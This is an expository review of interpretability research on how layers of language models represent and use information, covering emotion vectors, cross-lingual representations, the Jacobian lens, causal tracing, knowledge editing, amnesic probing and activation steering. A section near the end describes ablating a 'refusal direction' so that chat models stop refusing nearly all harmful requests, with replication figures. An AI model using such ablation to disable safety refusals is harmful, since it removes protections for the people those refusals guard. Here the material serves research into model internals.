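Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, 12 on each of 100 topics. At each layer, they averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for each emotion. They subtracted the average over all emotions to get one vector per emotion. To reduce structure unrelated to emotion, they removed from these vectors the top principal components of the model's activations on neutral text, using enough components to explain half the variance in those activations.

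Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. There, the first principal component of the 171 vectors explains 26% of the variance and orders the emotions from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second component explains 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, points out that other figures in the original paper give 27% and 14%.

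Psychologists call these two dimensions valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

The percentages describe differences between 171 averages. Averaging over 1,200 stories removes most of the variation between individual texts, so valence may account for much less than a quarter of the variance in the model's ordinary activations. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the arrangement and expected that a simple embedding of the emotion words might have a similar one.

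These directions affect the model's preferences. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector in middle layers, at the tokens describing an activity, the model's preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303 points.

### The same words after good news and bad

To find out what the vectors track at each depth, Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts that differ in one word or digit. In one pair, a user writes that things in a marriage have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party. At the word "hard" or "good", the "happy" vector's activation differs most in early layers. At the identical words about the party, the activation barely differs in early layers but still differs in late ones. The difference is very pronounced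 at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

In another pair of prompts, a user feels great after taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. The larger dose is life-threatening. Early layers show no systematic difference at the digit, but in late layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, although the user expresses only relief. The pattern is similar for negation. At the emotion word, activation in early layers is about the same for "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, but in late layers it drops to nearly zero for the negated version.

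Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers encode "the local emotional valence of words regardless of context" and that later layers represent "the emotion concept relevant to producing the upcoming sampled tokens". They call the early-middle layers "sensory" and the middle-late ones "action".

The comparisons support the claim about early layers well, but the architecture already makes it likely, because attention has combined little information by then. The claim about later layers is that they both carry context forward and represent the coming text. The party prompts are good evidence only that they carry context forward. If the activation at "party" still differs because the marriage was hard, it contains information about text the model has already processed, and the next word is the same in both versions.

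Comparing tokens gives better evidence about the coming text. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the reply's, such as one from a user who plans to drive all night without having slept. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of the message, at the colon, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The values in the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the message. As with harm and refusal, this is a difference between positions, so it doesn't show that the change happens between layers. The researchers also measured the reply's emotion with the same vectors rather than with independent ratings of the text.

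According to Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), emotion vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming output. They don't seem to record a lasting mood. While Claude writes a story, they can follow a character's emotion.

### Emotions in open models

Two teams have repeated the geometric part of the study. Hollowell used Gemma 2 27B, a model trained only to predict text, and 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models, the chat models Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers ran both sets through both models.

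| Model | Author of stories | First component and valence, highest correlation | Second component and arousal, highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 (layer 34 of 46) | 0.74 (layer 38) |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 (layer 23 of 32) | 0.17 (layer 18) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.45 (layer 26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 (layer 13 of 42) | 0.21 (layer 40) |
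| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.41 (layer 31) |

Valence is strongest in every model, with values close to Claude's 0.81. The comparison slightly favours the open models, because their values are the best from many layers, while Claude's comes from one. The two teams also used different human ratings.

The depth at which valence appears does not replicate. In Apertus, the correlation between valence and the first component is near zero for the first half of the network and passes 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B, it is high early on, and with Apertus's stories it falls to nearly zero by layer 18 and recovers only to about 0.2. Valence has more likely moved to a lower-ranked component than disappeared, because the researchers looked for it only on the first component, and the overall arrangement of the 171 vectors stays similar through the drop.

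The results for arousal are weaker. In the two small models, they depend heavily on who wrote the stories. In Gemma 2 27B, arousal's correlation with the second component changes sign several times before settling at layer 27, and Hollowell does not count the result as replicated. Part of the instability comes from the method, because components that explain similar shares of the variance can mix. At layer 31, for example, the second and third components explain 13.4% and 11.6%. Arousal was already readable at layer 26, one layer before it settled on a single component. The second component alone correlates with it there at only 0.41 in absolute value, but the best combination of the second and third reaches 0.71.

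Hollowell also tested how much of the arrangement exists before any layer runs. He averaged the embeddings of the words in each story and compared the resulting pattern of similarities between emotions with the pattern at layer 31. The match was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.89 over the first 12 layers, then rose to 0.98 over layers 22 to 26 and to 0.999 by layers 27 to 34. So for emotions averaged over many stories, about half of the network adds little to what the choice of words already provides. This agrees with the view that early layers encode the emotional tone of individual words.

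The emotion vectors begin to line up with the output vocabulary around the middle layers, roughly where their arrangement settles. Hollowell applied the logit lens to each vector and ranked the emotion's own word among all 256,000 tokens. The median rank improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23, though a rank of 5,400 is still far from an actual prediction.

Neither team steered its models or repeated the prompts about the party and the overdose. So although the valence axis has support in models other than Claude, the claim that later layers represent the emotion of the coming text does not yet.

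### Languages converge and separate again

Comparing languages gives a clearer version of the same test. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) used 1,000 questions with the same meanings in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. They recorded the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya expanse-8B.

In plots of the first two principal components, the languages form separate groups in the first layers, move closer together towards the middle, and separate again in the last layers. The distances between the languages' centroids also shrink and then grow. Japanese and Korean stay somewhat apart from the others even in the middle layers, while Dutch and Italian lie close to English throughout. Tezuka and Inoue attribute this to linguistic distance from English. In the first layers, script may matter just as much, because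 the last token's activation still depends mostly on the token itself.

A third measure concerns meaning. For each English question, the researchers found the five other English questions with the nearest activations. They then found the five nearest neighbours of its translation among the questions in that language, and counted how many of the five matched. The overlap was highest in the middle layers. Because this method compares activations only within a language, it shows that two languages arrange their questions similarly, but not that they occupy the same place. Two identical arrangements would score perfectly even if they were a fixed distance apart, which may be close to what happens with Japanese and Korean.

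Describing each language takes few directions in the first and last layers and more in the middle. Part of this pattern may be an artefact. The calculation, as described, doesn't subtract the mean activation, so a large mean would make a language appear to need few directions.

Tezuka and Inoue next looked for the parts of the network that produce the movement. A feed-forward block's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the activation of one neuron. If h is the activation just before the block, αv is one neuron's contribution and C is the centroid of the target group, the neuron's score is the average over sentences of

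cos(h + αv, C) − cos(h, C)

A positive score means the neuron moves activations towards the target. In layers 1 to 20, the target was the average of English and the other language, which stood for the shared space. In layers 21 to 32, it was the other language's centroid.

The researchers then switched off the 1,000 neurons that contributed most to the movement into the shared space, about 0.2% of all neurons. After that, translations were hardly more similar to the English originals than unrelated sentences were, at least for Japanese and Korean. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Switching off the top contributors also made the model worse at answering questions. The scores below measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, for questions that Llama3-8B normally answers fairly well.

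| Language | Normal score | Change without the 1,000 neurons | Change without 1,000 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

Tezuka and Inoue take this as evidence that the model has to move a question into the shared space to answer it. The pattern across languages does not fit that explanation well. Dutch and Italian need the least movement because they start out close to English, yet performance drops the most in these two languages. Their neurons overlap heavily and hardly respond to which language the text is in, so they may do general processing that any question needs. Repeating the test on English questions would help to decide between the two explanations. Random neurons are also a lenient comparison, since many of them may contribute little to the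 output.

The evidence is more consistent near the output. The neurons that move activations towards a particular language are mostly in the final layer and respond more selectively to that language. Switching off the top 1,000 of these neurons delays the separation of the languages in the last layers.

### A lens for words the model could output

The logit lens works poorly where the model uses different directions for the same concept at different depths. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens.

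Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer l and token t by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that token and at later ones. For tiny changes the relation is nearly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. The researchers averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of a token t and a token t′ that is either the same or later:

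J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Reading an activation h means multiplying it by J(l), normalising the result and applying the unembedding. If J(l) left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that "France" lies along (1, 0) at some middle layer, that later layers on average turn this into (0, 2), and that the unembedding vector of "France" is (0, 1). The logit lens then gives the middle-layer activation a score of 0 for "France", while the Jacobian lens gives it a score of 2.

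Averaging over prompts matters because the derivative for a single prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. The average shows which words an activation tends to make more likely, immediately or later. This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called its lens vector.

The researchers number the layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. Up to about layer 38, the lens mostly returns noise. From about 38 to 92, it returns abstract words that often persist across neighbouring tokens. The researchers call this band the workspace, after a theory of human consciousness. In the last few layers, the lens returns the predicted next token. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers and then, in later layers, the next piece of the word being copied.

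These boundaries come from the lens, which may fail in early layers. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran an experiment in which they replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From around layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So something does change around that depth, whether or not the lens fully captures it.

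### Spiders, ants and unspoken steps

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped an activation's coordinates along two lens vectors and changed nothing else. Claude normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

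Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to have computed the answer from the swapped concept. This counts against a trivial explanation of the result, that the vector for "ant" already contains some of the vector for "6".

The lens also provides causal evidence for a shared space between languages. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". This is a single example, but it directly tests whether the model uses the shared space, which the neighbour overlap between translations cannot do.

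### A few percent of the variance

At any one position, about 25 lens vectors are active above chance in the workspace layers. Together they explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions would. Lens vectors also account for little of the vectors for individual concepts. The researchers built these concept vectors by averaging, without the lens, and split each into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination held a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's squared length.

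That small part had most of the effect. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the small part moved the new item into the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, scaled to the same length. The small part was bound to have some advantage, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output. In the tests with unstated steps, swapping the small part still succeeded more often, at 61% against 28%.

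Principal component analysis could easily miss such directions, because together they have little variance, and it is divided among thousands of possible words. If 10% of the variance were spread evenly over 1,000 perpendicular directions, each would have 0.01%, while a component with 5% would have 500 times as much. A few components could not capture all these directions, because the lens vectors at workspace layers are spread across most of the activation space.

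If a dataset is built around one contrast, such as France and China, the first component could still capture that contrast. But it would mostly follow the parts of the difference that matter least for naming the concept. If the lens part holds 6.5% of the vector's squared length, its cosine with the whole vector is √0.065 ≈ 0.25, so the two are about 75 degrees apart.

### Where the sequence fits and where it fails

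A sequence of reading, processing and writing describes some computations well. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens at the final token showed 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The description also holds for the first layers, which read, and the last layers, which write, but only because the architecture nearly guarantees it.

The boundaries between early and later layers are less regular. The arrangement of emotions settles about halfway through Gemma 2 27B, valence appears on the first component somewhat later in Apertus and much earlier in Gemma-4-E4B, and the workspace starts about 38% of the way through Claude. These measures are too different to expect exact agreement, but they give no reason to assume that a model stops encoding the text and starts preparing a reply at a fixed depth.

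Representations of coming text also appear before the late layers. When Claude completed a rhyming couplet, the lens showed the planned rhyme "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. The middle layers thus held a word that the model would output several tokens later, while the last layers dealt with the next token.

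The picture fails most clearly for tasks that don't need the middle stage. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a wide band of layers. Accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. The design partly protected these last two tasks, because the researchers never removed the vectors of the ten most likely next tokens, which would often include the answer.

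In their language experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. The model may still have taken the language from the passage's tokens, which the researchers had not changed.

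A similar experiment on line length closes that gap. Claude continued text whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires tracking the character count. No numbers appeared in the lens, and exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties at every token did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count directly, numbers did appear, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore used the count in both tasks, but only the direct question led it to represent the count in a form the lens could detect.

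## Does the layer where a category is clearest store it or control behaviour?

The layer where a category is clearest may neither store it nor control behaviour. When BERT fills in a hidden word, a linear probe can read the word's part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Yet in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that removing this information harms the prediction most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. A layer's weights can store information that is hard to read from its activations, and the activations can also clearly represent information that later layers don't use.

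### Stored in weights, carried in activations

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The model computes new activations for each run. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", the weights must contain the link between them, because the prompt never mentions Seattle. During the run, the activations also come to carry information about Seattle, and may keep carrying it through many layers whose weights contain nothing about the Space Needle.

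A model's weights can store a fact, but they cannot store the category of a request the model has never seen. Instead, they contain a rule for recognising harmful requests, for example, which the model applies when a request arrives. So if harmful and harmless requests form two clusters at layer 14, the activations there carry the category, but the weights that implement the rule may be in layers 1 to 10.

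### How a category becomes clearer without new information

Rising separability looks like a gain in information, but no layer can add information about the prompt to the network as a whole. Write H(l) for the activations of all tokens after layer l. The weights are fixed, so H(l+1) is a function of H(l) alone. If Z is an input category, a theorem called the data-processing inequality gives

I(Z; H(l+1)) ≤ I(Z; H(l))

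where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality also covers response types if the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The whole reply is then a function of the prompt, so even the embeddings determine whether the model will refuse, although in practice one has to run the model to find out.

A single token can gain information because attention brings it in from other tokens. For instance, any information about a request's content at the closing token of a chat template must have come through attention. If a probe at that token improves between layers 5 and 15, attention may have brought in more information, or a feed-forward block may have converted information already there into a form the probe can use.

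A small example shows how a block can do this. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the category is the sign of x times y. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative. Together, x and y determine the category completely, but both centroids lie at the origin, so the difference in means is zero. The best-fitting logistic regression gives both coordinates a weight of zero and assigns every point a probability of one half, which is chance. Even the best flat boundary classifies only three of the four points correctly.

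A feed-forward block needs only two neurons to compute the product xy. One outputs x + y when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −x − y. Their sum is 2 if x and y have the same sign and 0 if they don't, so subtracting 1 gives xy. If the block writes this to a third coordinate, the positive points become (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the negative points have −1 as their third coordinate, so a linear probe can classify every point correctly. The activation holds two bits of information both before and after the block. If the next layer cancels x and y and leaves only the product, the activation loses one bit, but a linear probe can still classify every point correctly.

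Llama-3.1-8B shows a loosely similar pattern. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) compared each coordinate of the last token's activation with the same coordinate one step later. The mutual information between them fell sharply in the early layers, while their linear correlation, already above 0.8, kept rising. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model redistributes information into simpler, linear features. For normally distributed values with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), which rises with r, so the opposite trends mean that the values aren't normal or that the estimates are inaccurate. Measurements of single coordinates are also weak evidence about the total information, since information can move from one coordinate to another.

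### Following a fact through the network

To find which activations matter when a model recalls a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise in the embeddings of "Space Needle" hides the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The last run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one activation to its value from the clean run. The restored activation's indirect effect is

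P("Seattle" with noise and the activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring activations in late layers at the last token of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is expected because the model computes its prediction there.

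The effect at layer 15 shows that the activation there carries information used in the prediction, but that information may come from the weights of earlier layers. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, the effect reached 6.6 points for feed-forward blocks but only 1.6 for attention. They had to restore several neighbouring layers at once to get a measurable effect, so these figures can't isolate one layer's contribution.

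They next restored an activation while keeping the later feed-forward outputs at that token fixed at their noisy values. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, but restoring one in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. This is better evidence that the middle-layer feed-forward blocks compute something necessary for recall, because restoring an early activation helps only if those blocks can process it. Meng and colleagues proposed that the blocks take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

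To test whether these weights store facts, they changed them. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward block as a memory, in which a key k that represents the subject retrieves a value v:

Wk = v

ROME changes W so that the same key retrieves a new value that leads the model to a different answer, while changing what other keys retrieve as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. Success on the edited sentence alone is therefore weak evidence about where the model had stored the fact.

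### Editing works in layers that tracing does not pick out

If tracing locates a stored fact, an edit should work best at the traced layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model could state correctly, used ROME to edit each at nine layers, and measured how close the probability of the new answer came to 1.

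At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the goal was to make the model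 give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the goal most like tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured. An edit at one layer could then override what the others contribute. But Hase and colleagues note that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage to a model, so it should matter where information enters. Meng and colleagues had cited evidence that the order of layers can change with little effect, so the two groups disagree about whether the order matters as well as about what tracing is good for.

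More recent work confirms that the layers where tracing locates a fact can differ from the layers where editing it works. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. In LLaDA, editing worked best in the layers where tracing effects were largest, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already faded. Faulty tracing is an unlikely explanation, since two other ways of locating the fact agreed closely with tracing in both models.

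The high figure for LLaDA is consistent with the result for GPT-J, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts at each depth. These averages can rise and fall together even if tracing cannot be used to tell which individual facts are easy to edit at a given layer. Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by trying them all.

The layer that tracing identifies also depends on the prompt's wording. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris in GPT-2 XL to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence. They give only a few examples, but these fit a more systematic result in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), where tracing a general rule peaks in earlier layers when the prompt contains the rule's formula or a description of it, and in middle layers when it contains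 a particular instance. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026), for example, uses it to select seven neighbouring layers in each model, and reports a peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

An edit may also leave the old fact in place. Benz and colleagues prompted GPT-2 XL with "Elon Musk was born in" and applied the logit lens at each layer. "South", the start of "South Africa", became the top token at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the answer to Germany, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one, so in this example the edit seems to have added a shortcut instead.

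### Random attention heads work too

Interventions on activations have the same weakness. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They used probes to select the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. Adding the difference between the mean outputs for true and false answers at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the model represents truth in the selected heads.

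When they then trained the added vectors to give the best possible result, random sets of heads were often just as effective as the selected ones. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five could each match the effect of fine-tuning the whole model on its own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

A trained vector can introduce a behaviour, whereas a difference in means relies on something the head's output already contains. The result therefore shows that later layers respond to suitable input from many places, not that all heads represent truth equally. A successful intervention at one place is thus not evidence that the behaviour originates there. The original comparison with random heads is also less informative than it looks. The selected heads had an advantage from the start, because a head with a poor probe tends to give a noisy difference in means.

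### Removing what a probe can read

Amnesic probing tests whether removing a category that a probe can read makes the model's output worse. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word from BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until the new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations through the rest of BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

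A probe on BERT's final layer identified whether an unmasked word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer. Removing this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing the broad part of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered it to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it to 90%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much removal reduced word prediction accuracy, though six is very few for a correlation.

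The iterative method can remove far too much. To erase grammatical relations, such as subject or object, it removed 738 directions from activations with 768 coordinates. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares it with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which is 94.1% before any removal. Each control removes as many random directions as the method beside it.

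| Property removed | Iterative method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In two of the three cases, the iterative method did less damage than random removal, so its large drops are not evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection caused smaller drops, but they were much larger than those from random removal in all three cases. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results with still smaller drops. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, though less heavily than the original figures suggested.

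Elazar and colleagues also removed properties at earlier layers. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7, although the effect was small for the start of a phrase. So information that no longer matters at the final layer may have mattered earlier. When BERT could see the word, a probe could identify its broad part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11. These results come from the iterative method, so their exact size is doubtful, though the method passed the random control for broad part of speech.

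Later layers can also restore what the researchers removed. After they erased the broad part of speech of visible words at one of the first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. This can happen as in the product example, where a linear method finds nothing to remove from x and y because no linear classifier can use them, but the next feed-forward block can still compute xy. Attention can also bring in clues from neighbouring words. So if removing a category at one layer has no effect, the model may have rebuilt the category and used it later.

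### One refusal direction and many layers

The best-known study of refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), computed one direction for each of several chat models by taking the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating this direction at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it to their activations made them refuse harmless ones. The paper concludes that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Because the ablation covered every layer, it could not show which layers matter.

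A 2026 replication tested this on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. When the researcher ablated one layer at a time, layer 12 of 32 had the largest effect. The main experiment compared three ablations on 100 harmful requests. The refusal score in the last column measures how strongly the model's next-token scores favour a refusal.

| Direction removed | Layers | Requests not refused | Refusal score |
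|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction | All | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | All | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction | All except 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

Leaving layer 12 out of the ablation made no difference, and the researcher concludes that refusal is spread redundantly across layers. A simpler explanation is that the directions at layers 12 and 13 are similar, so the ablation at layer 13 also removes what layer 12 added to the residual stream. Only layer 13's own blocks can use it before then. The experiment shows that this is not enough to cause a refusal, but it does not show that other layers hold their own copies. A better test of redundancy would be to ablate a few layers and check whether the direction reappears afterwards, as Elazar and colleagues did for parts of speech.

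The three ablations are also hard to rank by behaviour, because all of them nearly eliminated refusals. The researcher detected refusals by keywords, and on inspection the few remaining in the first two conditions were false alarms. However, layer 12's direction scored better than the layers' own directions. A direction from an early layer may partly reflect wording, which would make it less effective. The experiment used only one model, so it is unclear how far these findings generalise.

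Refusal can also be spread redundantly across several directions. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their 11 refusal vectors had much the same effect, but that ablation still left several components of refusal in place. Using sparse autoencoders, they attribute this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal and to features specific to particular kinds that shape their style. Ablating one direction can therefore stop most refusals without removing everything in the activations that relates to refusing.

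### Why small changes often have no effect

Sometimes an intervention fails simply because it is too small. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts, A and B, and replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two:

h = h_A + α(h_B − h_A)

They raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps and measured how far the final activation moved from its value for prompt A. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output barely changed at first, jumped at some intermediate mixture, and then barely changed again. The researchers call the areas where the output hardly changes "stable regions". For more similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily, which they take as a sign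 that both activations lie in the same region.

The evidence linking regions to meaning comes from three similar and three dissimilar pairs in one small model, and the contrast was weaker in larger ones. The evidence for the jumps is broader, covering 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while untrained models changed almost linearly. Several other model families behaved similarly, but Gemma did not. The researchers always did the mixing after the first layer and mention only preliminary results for later layers.

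A toy model shows why the effect of an intervention should depend on how many layers follow it. Suppose a category is represented by one number, x, and each layer adds (x − x³)/2 to it. The values 1 and −1 stay as they are, and values in between move towards whichever of the two has the same sign. If an intervention lowers x from 1 to 0.6, the next three layers bring it back to 0.79, 0.94 and 0.99. But 0.05 and −0.05 end up at almost exactly 1 and −1 after ten layers, whereas after two layers they have reached only 0.11 and −0.11. With more layers remaining, the final value changes less with x when x is near 1 or −1, and more sharply when x is near 0.

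Real models seem to follow this pattern. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which the flat regions became more pronounced with more layers between the change and the measurement. Its experiments therefore alter activations at layer 2 and measure the response at the second-to-last layer. They rotate an activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and record the smallest angle at which the response passes a threshold. A small angle means the model is sensitive to that direction.

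Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether activations return after a disturbance. They moved the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B to various points in a space of principal components and followed it through the next six layers. After a shift at layer 0 or layer 7, activations tended to move back towards their original positions. After a shift at later layers, they also moved systematically, but not towards their original positions. The researchers call this result preliminary. An activation that returns within a few principal components may also still differ along the others.

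Steering may work best at a different layer from the one where the model normally makes its decision. A vector added early may fade as the many remaining layers correct it, while the same vector added later may push the activation over a boundary. The harmfulness direction causes the most refusals at layer 9 of Llama 3, which may be partly due to the vector's length and the number of layers left. Researchers can check this by varying the strength at each layer and comparing the results with random vectors of the same length.

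### What each kind of evidence supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the category better at this layer | The category is in a form that suits the probe | Whether the information is new to this token, and whether later layers use it |
| Restoring an activation brings back the answer | The activation carries something the answer needs | Which weights put it there |
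| Changing a layer's weights changes the answer | Later layers respond to what those weights now write | Whether the layer held the original fact |
| Removing a category does more harm than random removal | The model uses something in the removed directions | Whether it uses the category or something correlated with it |
| Removing a category does no harm | The output did not depend on those directions at that point | Whether the model has other copies or rebuilds the category |
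| Adding a vector changes behaviour | Later layers can respond to the vector at that strength | Whether they do so in ordinary runs |

To show that a layer stores a fact, researchers would have to erase the fact by changing that layer's weights, and show that equally large changes to other layers do not erase it. A good test of whether a layer controls behaviour would be to take two ordinary prompts that differ in the category and swap only the part of their activations that represents the category, at one layer and one token. The change would stay within the range that occurs in normal use, and repeating the swap at every layer would show where the output depends most on that part.
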